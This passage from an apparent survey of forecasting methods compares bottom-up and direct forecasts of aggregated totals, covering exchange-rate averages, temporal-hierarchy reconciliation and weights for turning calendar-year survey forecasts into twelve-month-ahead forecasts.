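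A wrong monthly model is a bigger problem, because a flaw that hardly affects the forecast for next month can greatly affect the forecast for a year. Suppose again that monthly growth is the sum of a persistent part x, 90 percent of which carries over from month to month, and a temporary part u, which accounts for three quarters of the variance of growth. The correlation between growth in neighbouring months is then 0.225. A forecaster who doesn't separate the two parts might fit a simpler model, in which the same fraction r of all growth carries over, and would estimate r at about 0.225.

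This model implies that a good month has almost no effect after the third month. When growth is 1 point above average, it predicts 0.29 points of extra growth over the next twelve months, but the true average effect is 1.61 points. The next table shows how much each method lowers the MSE for end-to-end growth over a year, compared with always predicting average growth:

| Method | Reduction in MSE, percent |
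|---|---|
| Correct monthly model | 16 |
| Regression on the previous year's growth | 12 |
| Monthly model with a single carry-over fraction | 3 |

The annual regression discards eleven twelfths of the observations and still beats the wrong monthly model by a wide margin.

Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues (2015), in *Forecasting with Temporal Hierarchies*, test this in simulations. They generate monthly series with a trend and a seasonal pattern, using coefficients estimated from Belgium's public deficit, and forecast the annual totals in both ways. They use two families of models. ARIMA models predict a series from its own past values and past shocks, while exponential smoothing (ETS) keeps running estimates of the level, trend and seasonal pattern. The table shows how much higher or lower the RMSE of the bottom-up forecast was than that of the direct one, in percent:

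| Forecaster's monthly and annual models | 4 years of data | 12 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct models, known coefficients | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Correct models, estimated coefficients | −5.3 | −9.5 | −7.1 | −3.4 |
| ARIMA models, chosen automatically | −64.2 | −1.2 | 5.9 | 27.9 |
| ETS models, chosen automatically | −20.9 | 69.1 | 101.6 | 150.4 |

The first row is close to zero because the series resembles one of the cases of equality, in which each month depends mainly on the same month a year earlier. In the second row, the bottom-up forecast benefits from the larger monthly sample, as the theory predicts. In the last two rows, the automatically chosen monthly models often missed the trend.

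A trend is easier to see in annual totals. Suppose a level rises by 0.1 a month and has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The change from one month to the next averages 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1.4, so the trend is almost invisible. The change in the annual total from one year to the next averages 14.4 with a standard deviation of 4.9. A monthly model that includes the trend can estimate it well from many years of data, but an automatic procedure may leave it out.

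The largest figures in the table make the danger look greater than it is. Athanasopoulos and colleagues forecast further ahead when they had more years of data, from one year in the first column to ten in the last, so the error from a missed trend had more time to grow. The ETS comparison is also uneven, because the ETS family contains the correct model for the annual totals but not for the monthly series.

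Forecasts from detailed data can also be less accurate when the model has too many coefficients. Kunst and Franses compared models of annual, quarterly and weekly data, with a separate seasonal coefficient for each of the 52 weeks in the weekly model. A fourth model groups the weeks into four periods of unequal length, each with about the same share of the variance. The annual forecasts cover the number of people working through the staffing company Randstad from 1995 to 2008 and US unemployment insurance claims from 1997 to 2011. The table gives each model's MSE as a percentage of the annual model's. For changes in claims, it gives results with the extra week in 53-week years either spread over the year or averaged with week 52.

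| Series | Weekly | Calendar quarters | Regrouped quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randstad, levels | 190 | 31 | 25 |
| Randstad, changes | 108 | 82 | 83 |
| Claims, levels, extra week spread | 253 | 90 | 52 |
| Claims, changes, extra week spread | 113 | 100 | 94 |
| Claims, changes, extra week averaged | 84 | 112 | 102 |

The weekly model was worst in four of the five rows, but the ranking is fragile. In the last row, treating one week differently moved the weekly model from last place to first. Kunst and Franses call the average MSE for the Randstad levels unreliable because the errors varied so much over only 14 years. Their simulations suggest that weekly data can still help if the forecaster uses fewer coefficients. When they restricted the weights on past weeks to a smooth curve, as in MIDAS, the weekly model beat the annual one with up to 20 years of data.

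In a 1995 study of US macroeconomic series, Rossana and Seater concluded that quarterly data "may be the best compromise" between the number of observations, measurement error and the distortion from aggregation (quoted by Athanasopoulos and colleagues).

### Evidence from demand forecasting

Firms that forecast demand for their products often use single exponential smoothing. This method gives the same forecast for every future month, and updates it by moving it a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest month's demand. Athanasopoulos and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Rostami-Tabar and others, which found that the method generally gave smaller errors when used to forecast longer totals directly.

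The finding is consistent with the theorem because smoothing wasn't the best method for the demand patterns in that study. Suppose monthly demand is independent around a fixed average, with a variance of 1, and the forecaster moves the forecast 20 percent of the way toward the latest demand each month. The forecast has a variance of 0.11 because it reacts to noise. Tripling it for a three-month total multiplies this variance by nine, to about 1, so the total's error variance is 3 + 1, or 4. Smoothing quarterly totals with the same 20 percent gives 3.33, since each update averages three months of noise. But tripling the historical average of monthly demand gives an error variance close to 3 if the record is long.

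*The impact of temporal aggregation on supply chains* makes the same criticism, that earlier researchers had shown the benefit of aggregation only for single exponential smoothing in cases where that method is not optimal. Aggregating first is still useful for a firm committed to smoothing, but the firm would probably gain more by checking whether its smoothing fraction is too high.

### Estimating by month and forecasting by quarter

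Grigoryeva and Ortega propose a hybrid of the two approaches. The forecaster estimates the model on monthly data, calculates the quarterly model it implies, and applies that model to the quarterly totals to produce the forecast. The larger monthly sample makes the coefficient estimates more precise, and the forecaster can update them every month.

Suppose a forecaster estimates r at 0.5 in the monthly growth model and wants to forecast end-to-end growth for the next quarter. The implied quarterly model has a coefficient of r³, or 0.125, on the previous quarter's growth and a moving-average coefficient of 0.167. The forecaster doesn't need to estimate either coefficient separately from the short quarterly sample.

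Grigoryeva and Ortega show that the hybrid can beat even the bottom-up forecast, because it sometimes passes less estimation error into the final forecast. They call the gains moderate, since estimation error is usually a small part of the total forecast error for a single series with a reasonably long history.

In the example, the hybrid would be less accurate than the bottom-up forecast. Replacing months with quarterly totals raises the error variance from 6.31 to 6.75, even if the forecaster knows r exactly. That increase of 0.44 is much larger than the 0.06 or so that estimating r from ten years of monthly data adds to the error variance of the bottom-up forecast. The hybrid is promising mainly where quarterly totals keep almost all the useful information in the monthly data. It also doesn't protect against a wrong monthly model, because its quarterly coefficients come from that model.

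### Monthly averages of daily exchange rates

Exchange rates suit bottom-up forecasting because daily data are plentiful and a very simple model describes them fairly well. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates*, published in December 2025, tests how much daily data improve forecasts of monthly averages.

The bank covers 83 countries and four kinds of exchange rate. A bilateral rate is the price of a currency in US dollars, and an effective rate is a weighted average against the currencies of a country's trading partners. Both come in a nominal version and a real version, which adjusts for differences in consumer prices.

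The forecasts run from January 2004 to September 2022 and use only data that a forecaster would have had at the end of each month. The bank estimates that countries publish consumer prices one to four months late, and it fills the gap by assuming that the latest known inflation rate continues. It also assumes that new trade weights become available after five years. No earlier study in its survey had made real-time forecasts of effective rates. All 37 papers it found on period-average rates (19 on effective rates and 18 on bilateral ones) estimated their models from averages and used the previous period's average as the benchmark.

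The bank first compares two no-change forecasts for the monthly average: the previous month's average and the last day's value. The table gives the RMSE of the last-day forecast divided by that of the previous-average forecast, and how often the last day's value correctly predicted whether the average would rise or fall. The figures are medians across countries.

| Exchange rate | RMSE ratio, 1 month ahead | RMSE ratio, 3 months | RMSE ratio, 12 months | Correct direction, 1 month, percent |
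|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated daily random walk | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 74 |
| Nominal bilateral | 0.76 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 71 |
| Real bilateral | 0.87 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 69 |
| Nominal effective | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 72 |
| Real effective | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 69 |

Nominal bilateral rates behave almost exactly like a random walk. One month ahead, the last-day forecast has an RMSE 24 percent lower than the previous-average forecast, and the difference is statistically significant in 96 percent of countries. For real effective rates, the reduction is only 3 percent and is significant in 46 percent of countries. At a one-year horizon, the choice of benchmark makes no difference, because future shocks are much larger than the difference between the two starting points.

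Forecasts of effective rates reduce RMSE surprisingly little, given that they get the direction right just as often. The bank takes the small gains as evidence that effective rates differ from a random walk. Another possible reason is that squared errors depend heavily on a few large movements, such as a partner country's devaluation, while the direction score counts every month equally. The published results don't separate these explanations.

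The bank then estimates simple models in which the next value depends only on the latest one. The bottom-up version fits the model to daily rates, predicts every day of the coming month and averages the predictions. The direct version fits the same model to monthly averages. One month ahead, the direct forecasts had the same median RMSE as the previous-average benchmark for all four kinds of rate. The bottom-up forecasts' RMSE was 24 percent lower for nominal bilateral rates, 12 percent lower for real bilateral rates and 5 percent lower for both kinds of effective rate.

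Most of these gains only reflect the weak benchmark, because averages are partly predictable even when daily rates are not. The next table shows the percentage of countries in which each model was significantly more accurate than a no-change forecast, one month ahead:

| Exchange rate | Daily model against previous average | Daily model against last day | Monthly-average model against last day |
|---|---|---|---|
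| Nominal bilateral | 74 | 3 | 1 |
| Real bilateral | 81 | 31 | 5 |
| Nominal effective | 54 | 37 | 6 |
| Real effective | 65 | 56 | 10 |

For nominal bilateral rates, the share of countries where the models appear to succeed falls from 74 percent to 3 percent, about what chance alone would produce in such a test, so there is almost no evidence that the models can predict these rates. The results for the other rates are stronger, and the bank presents them as the first evidence that real-time forecasts of period-average effective rates can beat the proper benchmark.

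The predictable part is small, though. For effective rates, the daily model's median RMSE is only about 1 or 2 percent below that of the last-day forecast. The 83 results are also not independent, because all the bilateral rates involve the US dollar and the effective rates share many trading partners. The share of countries with significant gains for the real effective rate is 56 percent in the full sample but 33 percent among countries whose currencies floated throughout. The percentages imply that this second group has only about nine countries, so the difference may be due to chance, but managed exchange rates may account for some of the predictability in the full sample.

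At longer horizons, the choice of model matters more than the choice of data. The bank compared applying a one-step model repeatedly with estimating a separate regression for each horizon. The two approaches were about equally accurate up to a year ahead. Three years ahead, the separate regressions for real bilateral rates had an RMSE 23 or 24 percent above that of the no-change benchmark, compared with 4 to 6 percent for the repeated one-step models.

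### Forecasting an average from end-of-period values

A forecaster without daily data can use period-end-point sampling, which means fitting a model to the last value in each month, forecasting the last value of a future month, and using that as the forecast of the month's average. This works very well for exchange rates, even though the last value and the average are different quantities.

The next table gives the median RMSE for bilateral rates, divided by that of the previous-average benchmark:

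| Model's data | Nominal, 1 month | Nominal, 3 months | Real, 1 month | Real, 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All daily values | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| End-of-month values | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Monthly averages | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

One well-chosen value a month is therefore almost as useful as about 21 daily ones, and much more useful than their average. Statistical agencies usually report effective rates only as averages, and the bank recommends that they publish end-of-period rates. The result also means that methods from the far larger literature on end-of-month exchange rates may work for averages too.

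The method works because a random walk has the same expected value on every future day, so the forecast for the last day is also the forecast for the average. It is less accurate when a series returns quickly to its normal level. If a rate is 10 percent above its long-run level and closes 1 percent of the remaining gap each day, it will average 9.0 percent above that level over the next 21 days but will be only 8.1 percent above it on the last day.

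If a series has a trend, using the last month's forecast as the period average causes a larger error over longer periods. With steady inflation of 0.25 percent a month, the December price level is about 1.4 percent above the year's average, so using a December forecast as the annual average would overstate it by that amount. A forecaster of prices or GDP should forecast the whole path and average it, or at least subtract the expected difference from the December forecast.

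### Reconciling forecasts made at every frequency

A forecaster can also forecast the months, quarters and year separately and then adjust all the forecasts so that they add up. Athanasopoulos and colleagues call this nesting of months within quarters within the year a temporal hierarchy. The adjustment, known as reconciliation, combines seasonal detail from the monthly forecasts with the trend from the annual forecast.

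The summing matrix S records how the periods fit together. For one quarter and its three months, it is

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Month 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Month 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Month 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Multiplying S by any three monthly values gives four figures: the three months and the quarter, which equals their sum. For a full year of monthly data, Athanasopoulos and colleagues also include two-month, four-month and half-year totals, so S has 28 rows.

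Suppose that the monthly forecasts are 100, 102 and 104, which add up to 306, while a separate quarterly model predicts 312. Reconciliation looks for three monthly values that, together with their total, stay as close as possible to all four original forecasts. Closeness is a weighted sum of squared changes, with a smaller weight on forecasts that are likely to have larger errors. If ŷ is the list of original forecasts and W a matrix with their error variances on its diagonal, the reconciled list is

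ỹ = S(SᵀW⁻¹S)⁻¹SᵀW⁻¹ŷ

If each monthly forecast has an error variance of 1 and the quarterly forecast has 3, each month rises by 1. The reconciled months are 101, 103 and 105, and the quarter is 309, halfway between the sum of the original monthly forecasts and the direct quarterly forecast. If the quarterly forecast has a variance of 9, each month rises by 0.5 and the quarter is 307.5. If all four variances are 1, which is equivalent to ordinary least squares, each month rises by 1.5 and the quarter is 310.5.

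Ideally, W would also contain the covariances between the errors, but a few years of data are not enough to estimate them all. Athanasopoulos and colleagues therefore set them to zero and test three ways of choosing the variances. The first estimates a variance for every position in the hierarchy, the second estimates one for each frequency, and the third, structural scaling, assumes that the variance is proportional to the number of months in the total. Structural scaling requires no record of past errors, so it also works with forecasts based on judgement.

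They applied reconciliation to 1,428 monthly series from the M3 competition, a well-known forecasting contest. The table shows the change in average absolute error relative to separate forecasts at each frequency, in percent, with structural scaling for the reconciled forecasts:

| Target | ETS, bottom-up | ETS, reconciled | ARIMA, bottom-up | ARIMA, reconciled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | −19.6 | −25.1 | −28.6 | −33.4 |
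| Half-year | 0.6 | −5.4 | −3.4 | −9.9 |
| Quarter | 2.4 | −2.8 | −3.6 | −9.1 |
| Month | 0.0 | −3.9 | 0.0 | −3.4 |

Both methods were much more accurate for the year than a direct annual forecast, probably because many series are too short for a good annual model. For quarters, bottom-up forecasts were slightly worse than direct ones with ETS and slightly better with ARIMA. The reconciled forecasts were more accurate in every row, including the monthly one, so using the longer totals can help even a forecaster who needs only monthly forecasts.

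The gains depend on the weights and on how good the original forecasts are. For the contest's 756 quarterly series, structural scaling made the quarterly ARIMA forecasts 5.5 percent worse, while estimating one variance for each frequency made them 1.1 percent better. The best reconciled forecasts had a slightly smaller percentage error than the best method in the original contest for monthly series (13.61 against 13.85) but a larger one for quarterly series (9.70 against 8.96).

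In simulations with known models, using the wrong ETS models with 40 years of data made the bottom-up annual forecast 150 percent worse than the direct one, while the reconciled annual forecast was 1.8 percent better than the direct one. Reconciliation also improved the monthly forecasts by 17 percent, because they picked up the trend from the annual totals. When the models were correct and only the coefficients needed estimating, reconciliation was slightly less accurate than bottom-up forecasting. With 12 years of data, it lowered the RMSE for annual totals by 7.9 percent, compared with 9.5 percent for bottom-up forecasting, and raised the monthly RMSE by 0.5 percent. Reconciliation therefore protects a forecaster who doubts the monthly model, with little loss of accuracy if the model is correct.

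Athanasopoulos and colleagues also forecast 13 weekly series on emergency departments in the UK, such as attendances and waits of more than four hours. Reconciliation reduced errors by 16 to 19 percent for forecasts 1, 4 and 13 weeks ahead. The error for the year fell by 43 percent, but this is weak evidence because the annual models had only three full years of data and made a single forecast for each series. The comparison also does not include bottom-up forecasts.

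Not all growth rates fit the summing matrix as neatly as levels. End-to-end log growth fits exactly, since the quarter's growth is the sum of its months' growth. For period-average growth, the quarter's row has to contain 1, ⅔ and ⅓ instead of three ones, and the forecaster has to subtract the known carry-over from the quarterly forecast first. Suppose the carry-over is 0.2 points and the growth forecast for each month is 0.1. The monthly forecasts then imply quarterly growth of 0.4, while the direct forecast is 0.6. If both quarterly figures deserve equal weight and the monthly errors are independent with equal variances, the reconciled quarterly forecast is 0.5, and the three monthly forecasts rise by 0.064, 0.043 and 0.021 points. The first month's forecast changes most because it has the largest weight.

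Because the weights are approximate, the reconciled growth rates are only approximately consistent. It is safer to convert the forecasts to levels, reconcile those, and calculate growth from the reconciled levels, which add up exactly.

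## Turning calendar-year forecasts into twelve-month-ahead forecasts

Most people who use forecasts never see the monthly path behind them. Every month, Consensus Economics asks forecasters to predict growth and inflation for the current calendar year and the next. Anyone who wants a twelve-month-ahead forecast of either variable usually has to work it out from its two calendar-year forecasts.

Economists want twelve-month-ahead forecasts because calendar-year forecasts are hard to compare over time. Forecasters disagree much less about the current year in December than in January. This seasonal pattern would have distorted the results of *Disagreement Among Forecasters in G7 Countries* (Dovern, Fritsche and Slacalek, 2009), which studies how disagreement changes in recessions and under independent central banks.

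### The usual shortcut

Their solution was to weight each calendar year by its share of the twelve-month window. If t is the number of the survey month, then

twelve-month forecast ≈ (13 − t)/12 × this year's forecast + (t − 1)/12 × next year's forecast

In November, this year's forecast gets a weight of 2/12 and next year's gets 10/12. Knüppel and Vladu list ten other studies, published between 1998 and 2015, that used this shortcut.

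Respondents to the Consensus survey forecast the growth of annual averages, so nearly half of the triangular weight in this year's forecast is on last year's months. The shortcut instead treats this year's forecast as a forecast of growth during this year.

For example, suppose that prices normally rise 0.2 percent a month but rose 1.2 percent last October. In January, a forecaster expects 0.2 percent in every future month, so the forecast for the next twelve months is about 2.4 percent. The calendar-year forecast is about 3.15 percent because last October's increase has a weight of 9/12 in this year's annual-average inflation. In January, the shortcut puts all the weight on this year's forecast and overstates expected twelve-month inflation by 0.75 percentage points. It ignores next year's forecast, which is 2.4 percent.

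### Choosing the weight that minimises the error

Knüppel and Vladu first write the target and both survey forecasts as weighted sums of the same monthly growth rates. The next table shows some of the weights for a survey in June, when the latest known month is May and the target covers June to the following May.

| Growth in | Twelve-month target | This year's forecast | Next year's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
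| December, last year | 0 | 11/12 | 0 |
| March, this year | 0 | 10/12 | 2/12 |
| June, this year | 1 | 7/12 | 5/12 |
| December, this year | 1 | 1/12 | 11/12 |
| March, next year | 1 | 0 | 10/12 |
| June, next year | 0 | 0 | 7/12 |

Let a, b and c be the weights in the last three columns, and let w be the weight on this year's forecast, so that next year's gets 1 − w. The gap between the target and the combined forecast is then

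gap = sum of [(aⱼ − cⱼ) − w(bⱼ − cⱼ)]gⱼ over all months j

The term gⱼ is actual growth for past months and the forecaster's prediction for future months. Each column of weights sums to 12, so average growth cancels out of the gap.

The expected squared gap is a quadratic function of w. Setting its slope to zero gives

w* = MΩNᵀ / (NΩNᵀ)

where M is the row of differences a − c, N is the row of differences b − c, and Ω holds the variances and covariances of the monthly growth rates and predictions. This is the slope from regressing the difference between the target and next year's forecast on the difference between this year's forecast and next year's.

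In the simplest case, monthly growth is independent from month to month. The best forecast for every future month is then the same constant average, so only the known months can create a gap between the combined calendar-year forecasts and the twelve-month-ahead forecast. Because the twelve-month-ahead forecast gives those months no weight, the best combination gives them as little as possible.

In January, the last known month is December, and next year's forecast depends only on growth from February of this year onward. The optimal rule therefore puts all the weight on next year's forecast and makes no error, while the shortcut puts all the weight on this year's. The shortcut's error is a weighted sum of last year's surprises, with weights from 1/12 to 11/12, and its RMSE is 1.87 times the standard deviation of monthly growth.

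The next table applies the formula to later surveys, assuming a monthly standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points.

| Survey month | Shortcut weight on this year | Optimal weight on this year | Shortcut RMSE, points | Optimal RMSE, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| March | 0.83 | −0.01 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| June | 0.58 | −0.07 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| September | 0.33 | −0.06 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
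| December | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The optimal weight w is slightly negative for much of the year because next year's forecast also puts weight on months that are already known, and more of them as the year goes on. By June, these include February, with a weight of 1/12, and May, with a weight of 4/12. This year's forecast has much larger weights on the same months, so subtracting a little of it removes some of their growth. With w at −0.07, the weight on February falls from 0.08 to about 0.02. The subtraction also puts a small negative weight on last year's months, which limits how far below zero w should go.

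By December the choice of weight hardly matters, and neither method is accurate. Next year's forecast now contains a lot of known growth, and this year's contains even more. A forecast for the year after next would help, because with independent growth it contains no known months. The ECB's Survey of Professional Forecasters collects such forecasts, and Knüppel and Vladu extended their formula to more than two calendar years to use them.

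### Persistent growth

If growth is persistent, recent months help predict the next twelve, and Ω has to include the covariances between past growth and the predictions. The next table shows the optimal weight on this year's forecast for three values of r, the monthly persistence used in earlier examples.

| Survey month | Shortcut | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
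| March | 0.83 | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| June | 0.58 | −0.07 | −0.04 | 0.00 |
| September | 0.33 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| December | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

With r = 0.8, high inflation late last year implies fairly high inflation for several more months. This effect has faded by most of the months that next year's forecast covers, so in January, giving some weight to this year's forecast improves the estimate.

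Knüppel and Vladu describe the weights as very robust to the assumed covariances. From June onwards, the optimal weight changes by less than 0.1 across the table, but the weights are less robust in January. Even in January, a wrong assumption is usually better than the shortcut. If an economist assumes independence when r is 0.5, the January MSE is 90 percent below the shortcut's. If r is 0.8, the same assumption gives an MSE 47 percent below the shortcut's, compared with 86 percent for the correct weight.

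Simon Price of Essex Business School, who discussed Knüppel and Vladu at an ECB workshop in June 2016, found it "remarkable" in hindsight that anyone had used the shortcut. His main reservation was about persistence, because Knüppel and Vladu set r to zero for GDP, partly because Patton and Timmermann's estimates of it depend so heavily on the method. Price pointed out that NIESR's estimates of monthly UK GDP were significantly autocorrelated, plausibly because special factors soon reverse. Reversals imply a negative r, but this would make little difference here, since an r of −0.3 changes the optimal January weight only from zero to −0.06.

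For inflation, Price estimated an r of about 0.3 in the euro area and suggested choosing the value by testing it on part of the sample. Knüppel and Vladu had also tried estimated values of r for inflation, and their results hardly changed. Price also asked whether the negative weights came from base effects, the influence of past price changes on annual rates. The formula suggests that they do, since they are meant to offset growth that has already happened.

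### The test on Consensus Economics forecasts

Four times a year, Consensus Economics also asks forecasters for year-on-year growth in each of the coming quarters, so Knüppel and Vladu could compare their approximation with actual forecasts for four quarters ahead. In March, for instance, the target is growth from the first quarter of this year to the first quarter of next year. Their comparison used average forecasts for twelve countries and the euro area, starting as early as 1989 and ending in 2015, and left out inflation forecasts affected by large increases in value-added tax.

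The next table gives the weights on this year's forecast and roughly how many times larger the shortcut's MSE was, on average across countries. The weights differ from the earlier ones because the target compares quarterly averages and, for GDP, because forecasters know less about recent months.

| Survey | Shortcut weight | Optimal weight, inflation | Optimal weight, GDP | Shortcut MSE relative to optimal, inflation | Shortcut MSE relative to optimal, GDP |
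|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 3 times | 2 times |
| June | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 5 times | 10 times |
| September | 0.25 | −0.07 | −0.08 | 3 times | 6 times |
| December | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.03 | about equal | about equal |

Over all four surveys, the optimal weights had a lower MSE than the shortcut for both variables in every country. On average, their MSE was 42 percent of the shortcut's for inflation and 38 percent for GDP growth. The gains were smallest for Italian inflation, where the MSE was about 80 percent of the shortcut's, and for Spanish GDP growth, where it was about 90 percent. These figures come from the 2016 version of the study. Knüppel and Vladu describe the gains as "sizeable" in their 2025 article.

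In all these surveys, the optimal weight is so close to zero that next year's forecast alone would do nearly as well. Anyone without the formula can use this as a rule of thumb, but *Approximating fixed-horizon forecasts using fixed-event forecasts (replication data)* (Knüppel and Vladu, 2024) includes code that calculates the weights.

The test measures how closely the approximation matches forecasters' stated expectations, but not whether those expectations were accurate, which Price thought worth checking. Price also noted that forecasters' calendar-year and quarterly forecasts may be inconsistent with each other. Fewer people answered the quarterly questions (on average, 17 instead of 27 in the euro area), so some of the remaining error comes from comparing different groups.

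### Consequences for research on expectations

Dovern and colleagues gave two reasons for trusting this approximation. They used disagreement only as the dependent variable in their regressions, so errors in measuring it would not bias the results if those errors were unrelated to the explanatory variables. They also cited earlier work by Dovern and Fritsche, which compared approximated and actual forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. The correlation between disagreement in the two sets was about 0.8 to 0.9 when disagreement was measured by the standard deviation, and 0.6 to 0.9 when it was measured by the interquartile range, which Dovern and colleagues used.

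Knüppel and Vladu's results partly support this defence. In forecasts made since 2007, disagreement about GDP growth calculated using the shortcut had an average correlation of 0.74 with true disagreement, almost the same as when using the optimal weights. For inflation, the correlation was 0.63 using the shortcut and 0.73 using the optimal weights.

The level of disagreement is less reliable. The shortcut understated the standard deviation across forecasters by 0.13 points for inflation and 0.15 for GDP growth, about twice as much as the optimal weights did. Every forecaster knows the same past data, so putting more weight on past months makes forecasters appear to agree more than they do.

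The shortcut also causes errors when the calendar-year forecasts are not triangular sums. Yetman (2018), in *The perils of approximating fixed-horizon inflation forecasts with fixed-event forecasts*, studied individual forecasts of US fourth-quarter-to-fourth-quarter inflation from 1990 to early 2017. To approximate inflation over the four quarters after the first quarter, the shortcut adds ¾ of this year's forecast to ¼ of next year's. If annualised inflation is 5 percent in the first quarter and 2 percent after that, this year's forecast is about 2.75 percent and the shortcut gives about 2.6 percent. Inflation over those four quarters is actually 2 percent, because they don't include the first quarter.

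Yetman compared the shortcut with the same forecasters' quarterly predictions. The average absolute error was usually between 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points, or about 10 percent of the level of inflation. When the window matched a calendar year and no approximation was needed, the differences were below 0.1 points and came mostly from rounding or from forecasters whose annual and quarterly answers didn't agree. In 1.4 percent of cases the two answers were more than a point apart, so Price's concern about consistency has some basis.

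The errors were largest around recessions. In one comparison, the median approximated forecast for 2001 was 0.6 points above the median actual forecast, and the middle halves of the two distributions did not overlap. This weakens the first part of Dovern and colleagues' defence, because they wanted to measure the effect of recessions, among other things. But Yetman compared the levels of inflation forecasts, and errors in measuring disagreement may follow a different pattern.

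Economists also use the persistence of inflation forecasts to judge whether people trust a central bank's inflation target. If a high forecast one year tends to follow a high forecast the year before, expectations look poorly anchored. The shortcut changed estimated persistence significantly in about half of Yetman's comparisons, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. This bias also differed between the two halves of the sample by as much as 0.3, about as large as the persistence itself, so a researcher using the shortcut could easily mistake a change in the bias for a change in the central bank's credibility.

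Yetman proposes a partial correction. It assumes that each forecast is a mixture of the latest inflation rate and a long-run anchor, such as the central bank's target, with the weight on the latest rate falling as exp(−k/B), where k is the number of months to the end of the forecast period. B measures how slowly the influence of current inflation fades. The weight on this year's forecast that reproduces a twelve-month forecast is then

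x(k) = [exp(−12/B) − exp(−(k + 12)/B)] / [exp(−k/B) − exp(−(k + 12)/B)]

With six months left in the year and B at 12, this gives a weight of 0.38 instead of the shortcut's 0.50. The weight is lower because the influence of current inflation fades quickly at first and then more slowly, while the shortcut assumes it fades at a constant rate.

Yetman estimated B separately for 65 forecasters who answered the survey at least 20 times. The correction reduced the average absolute error by 13 percent and the MSE by 21 percent. It helped little with persistence, where the error grew in five of the eight comparisons. If monthly inflation were independent, Knüppel and Vladu's formula would put even more weight on next year's forecast here, because any known month in this year's forecast would be pure noise.

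Both methods use only the forecasts from a single survey. Winkelried (2017) instead uses a state-space model and the whole history of calendar-year forecasts to estimate expectations at every horizon. The paper applies this model to inflation in Chile, Colombia, Mexico and Peru. Earlier surveys can add information, but the model requires more assumptions about how expectations evolve.

### Whole distributions

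The US survey also asks respondents for the probability that growth or inflation will fall in each of several ranges, for this calendar year and the next. *From Fixed-event to Fixed-horizon Density Forecasts* (Ganics, Rossi and Sekhposyan, 2021) develops a method for combining these probabilities, which Knüppel and Vladu's formula can't do because it is for point forecasts.

They average the respondents' probabilities and fit a smooth curve to them, either a normal distribution or one that allows for skewness. The twelve-month distribution is then a mixture of the two calendar-year distributions:

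F(y) = wF₀(y) + (1 − w)F₁(y)

F₀(y) is the probability that this year's figure is at most y, and F₁(y) is the same probability for next year. If the probability of growth below 1 percent is 40 percent this year and 10 percent next year, weighting the two years equally gives a probability of 25 percent. The combined distribution can have two peaks if the forecasts for the two years are very different, as it did for GDP growth in the second quarter of 2009.

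Ganics and colleagues choose the weights by calibration. Like Mogliani and Odendahl, they start from the percentiles at which past outcomes fell. If the distributions are well calibrated, a tenth of the outcomes will fall below the 10th percentile, half below the 50th, and so on. Let S(p) be the share of outcomes at or below percentile p, with p measured from 0 to 1. The weights minimise

the integral of [S(p) − p]² / [p(1 − p)] from p = 0 to 1

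The denominator is small near 0 and 1, so errors in the tails count for more. The survey is quarterly, so there are four weights. Ganics and colleagues calculate all four from a two-parameter curve, which they re-estimate every quarter from a window of 60 quarters. They require that the weight on the current year never rises as the year goes on.

For GDP growth, the estimated weight on this year's distribution is highest in the first quarter and lowest in the fourth. For inflation, this year's distribution gets almost all the weight in every quarter, the opposite of Knüppel and Vladu's result for point forecasts. Ganics and colleagues explain that next year's inflation distribution was badly calibrated, so including it would have made the mixture worse. The weights therefore depend on how well each distribution fit past outcomes as well as on timing. Inflation was fairly stable in this sample,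 which ends in 2020. When inflation is changing quickly, this year's distribution might be a much worse guide to the next four quarters.

The next table shows the percentage of outcomes that fell within ranges meant to contain 50, 70 and 90 percent of them, for 90 surveys from late 1997 to early 2020. The first two rows use normal distributions with different weights. The third centers a normal distribution on the survey's point forecast and bases its width on past errors.

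| Method | GDP, 50 | GDP, 70 | GDP, 90 | Inflation, 50 | Inflation, 70 | Inflation, 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated weights | 47 | 67 | 77 | 51 | 69 | 86 |
| Shortcut weights | 40 | 58 | 77 | 58 | 77 | 91 |
| Past errors | 66 | 76 | 91 | 61 | 77 | 96 |

The calibrated weights did well for the 50 and 70 percent ranges, but their 90 percent range for GDP growth missed nearly a quarter of outcomes. In a test of the whole distribution, the calibrated weights passed for both GDP growth and inflation, while the shortcut passed only for GDP growth.

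Better calibration did not clearly improve the forecasts. On a score that rewards distributions that are narrow and close to the outcome, the calibrated weights were slightly better than the shortcut for GDP growth and slightly worse for inflation, and neither difference was significant. They were clearly worse than the shortcut at predicting whether inflation would be 1 percent or lower. They beat a standard statistical model of the economy on the overall score for both variables. A model by Clark, McCracken and Mertens scored best, but its lead was not significant. Like the survey-based ranges of Clark, Ganics and Mertens, it starts from point forecasts and the size of past updates.

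The calibration method can also forecast a different kind of growth rate from the one in the survey, because the only data it needs on the new target are past outcomes. Ganics and colleagues used it to turn distributions for annual-average growth into one for growth from fourth quarter to fourth quarter, the measure that the Federal Reserve projects. For 2017, their 70 percent range was narrower than the Fed's and its centre was closer to the outcome, though one year is weak evidence of which is better. The method needs a long record of probability forecasts and outcomes, so it doesn't work for a new survey. Knüppel and Vladu's weights need no such record if the user assumes a value for r.
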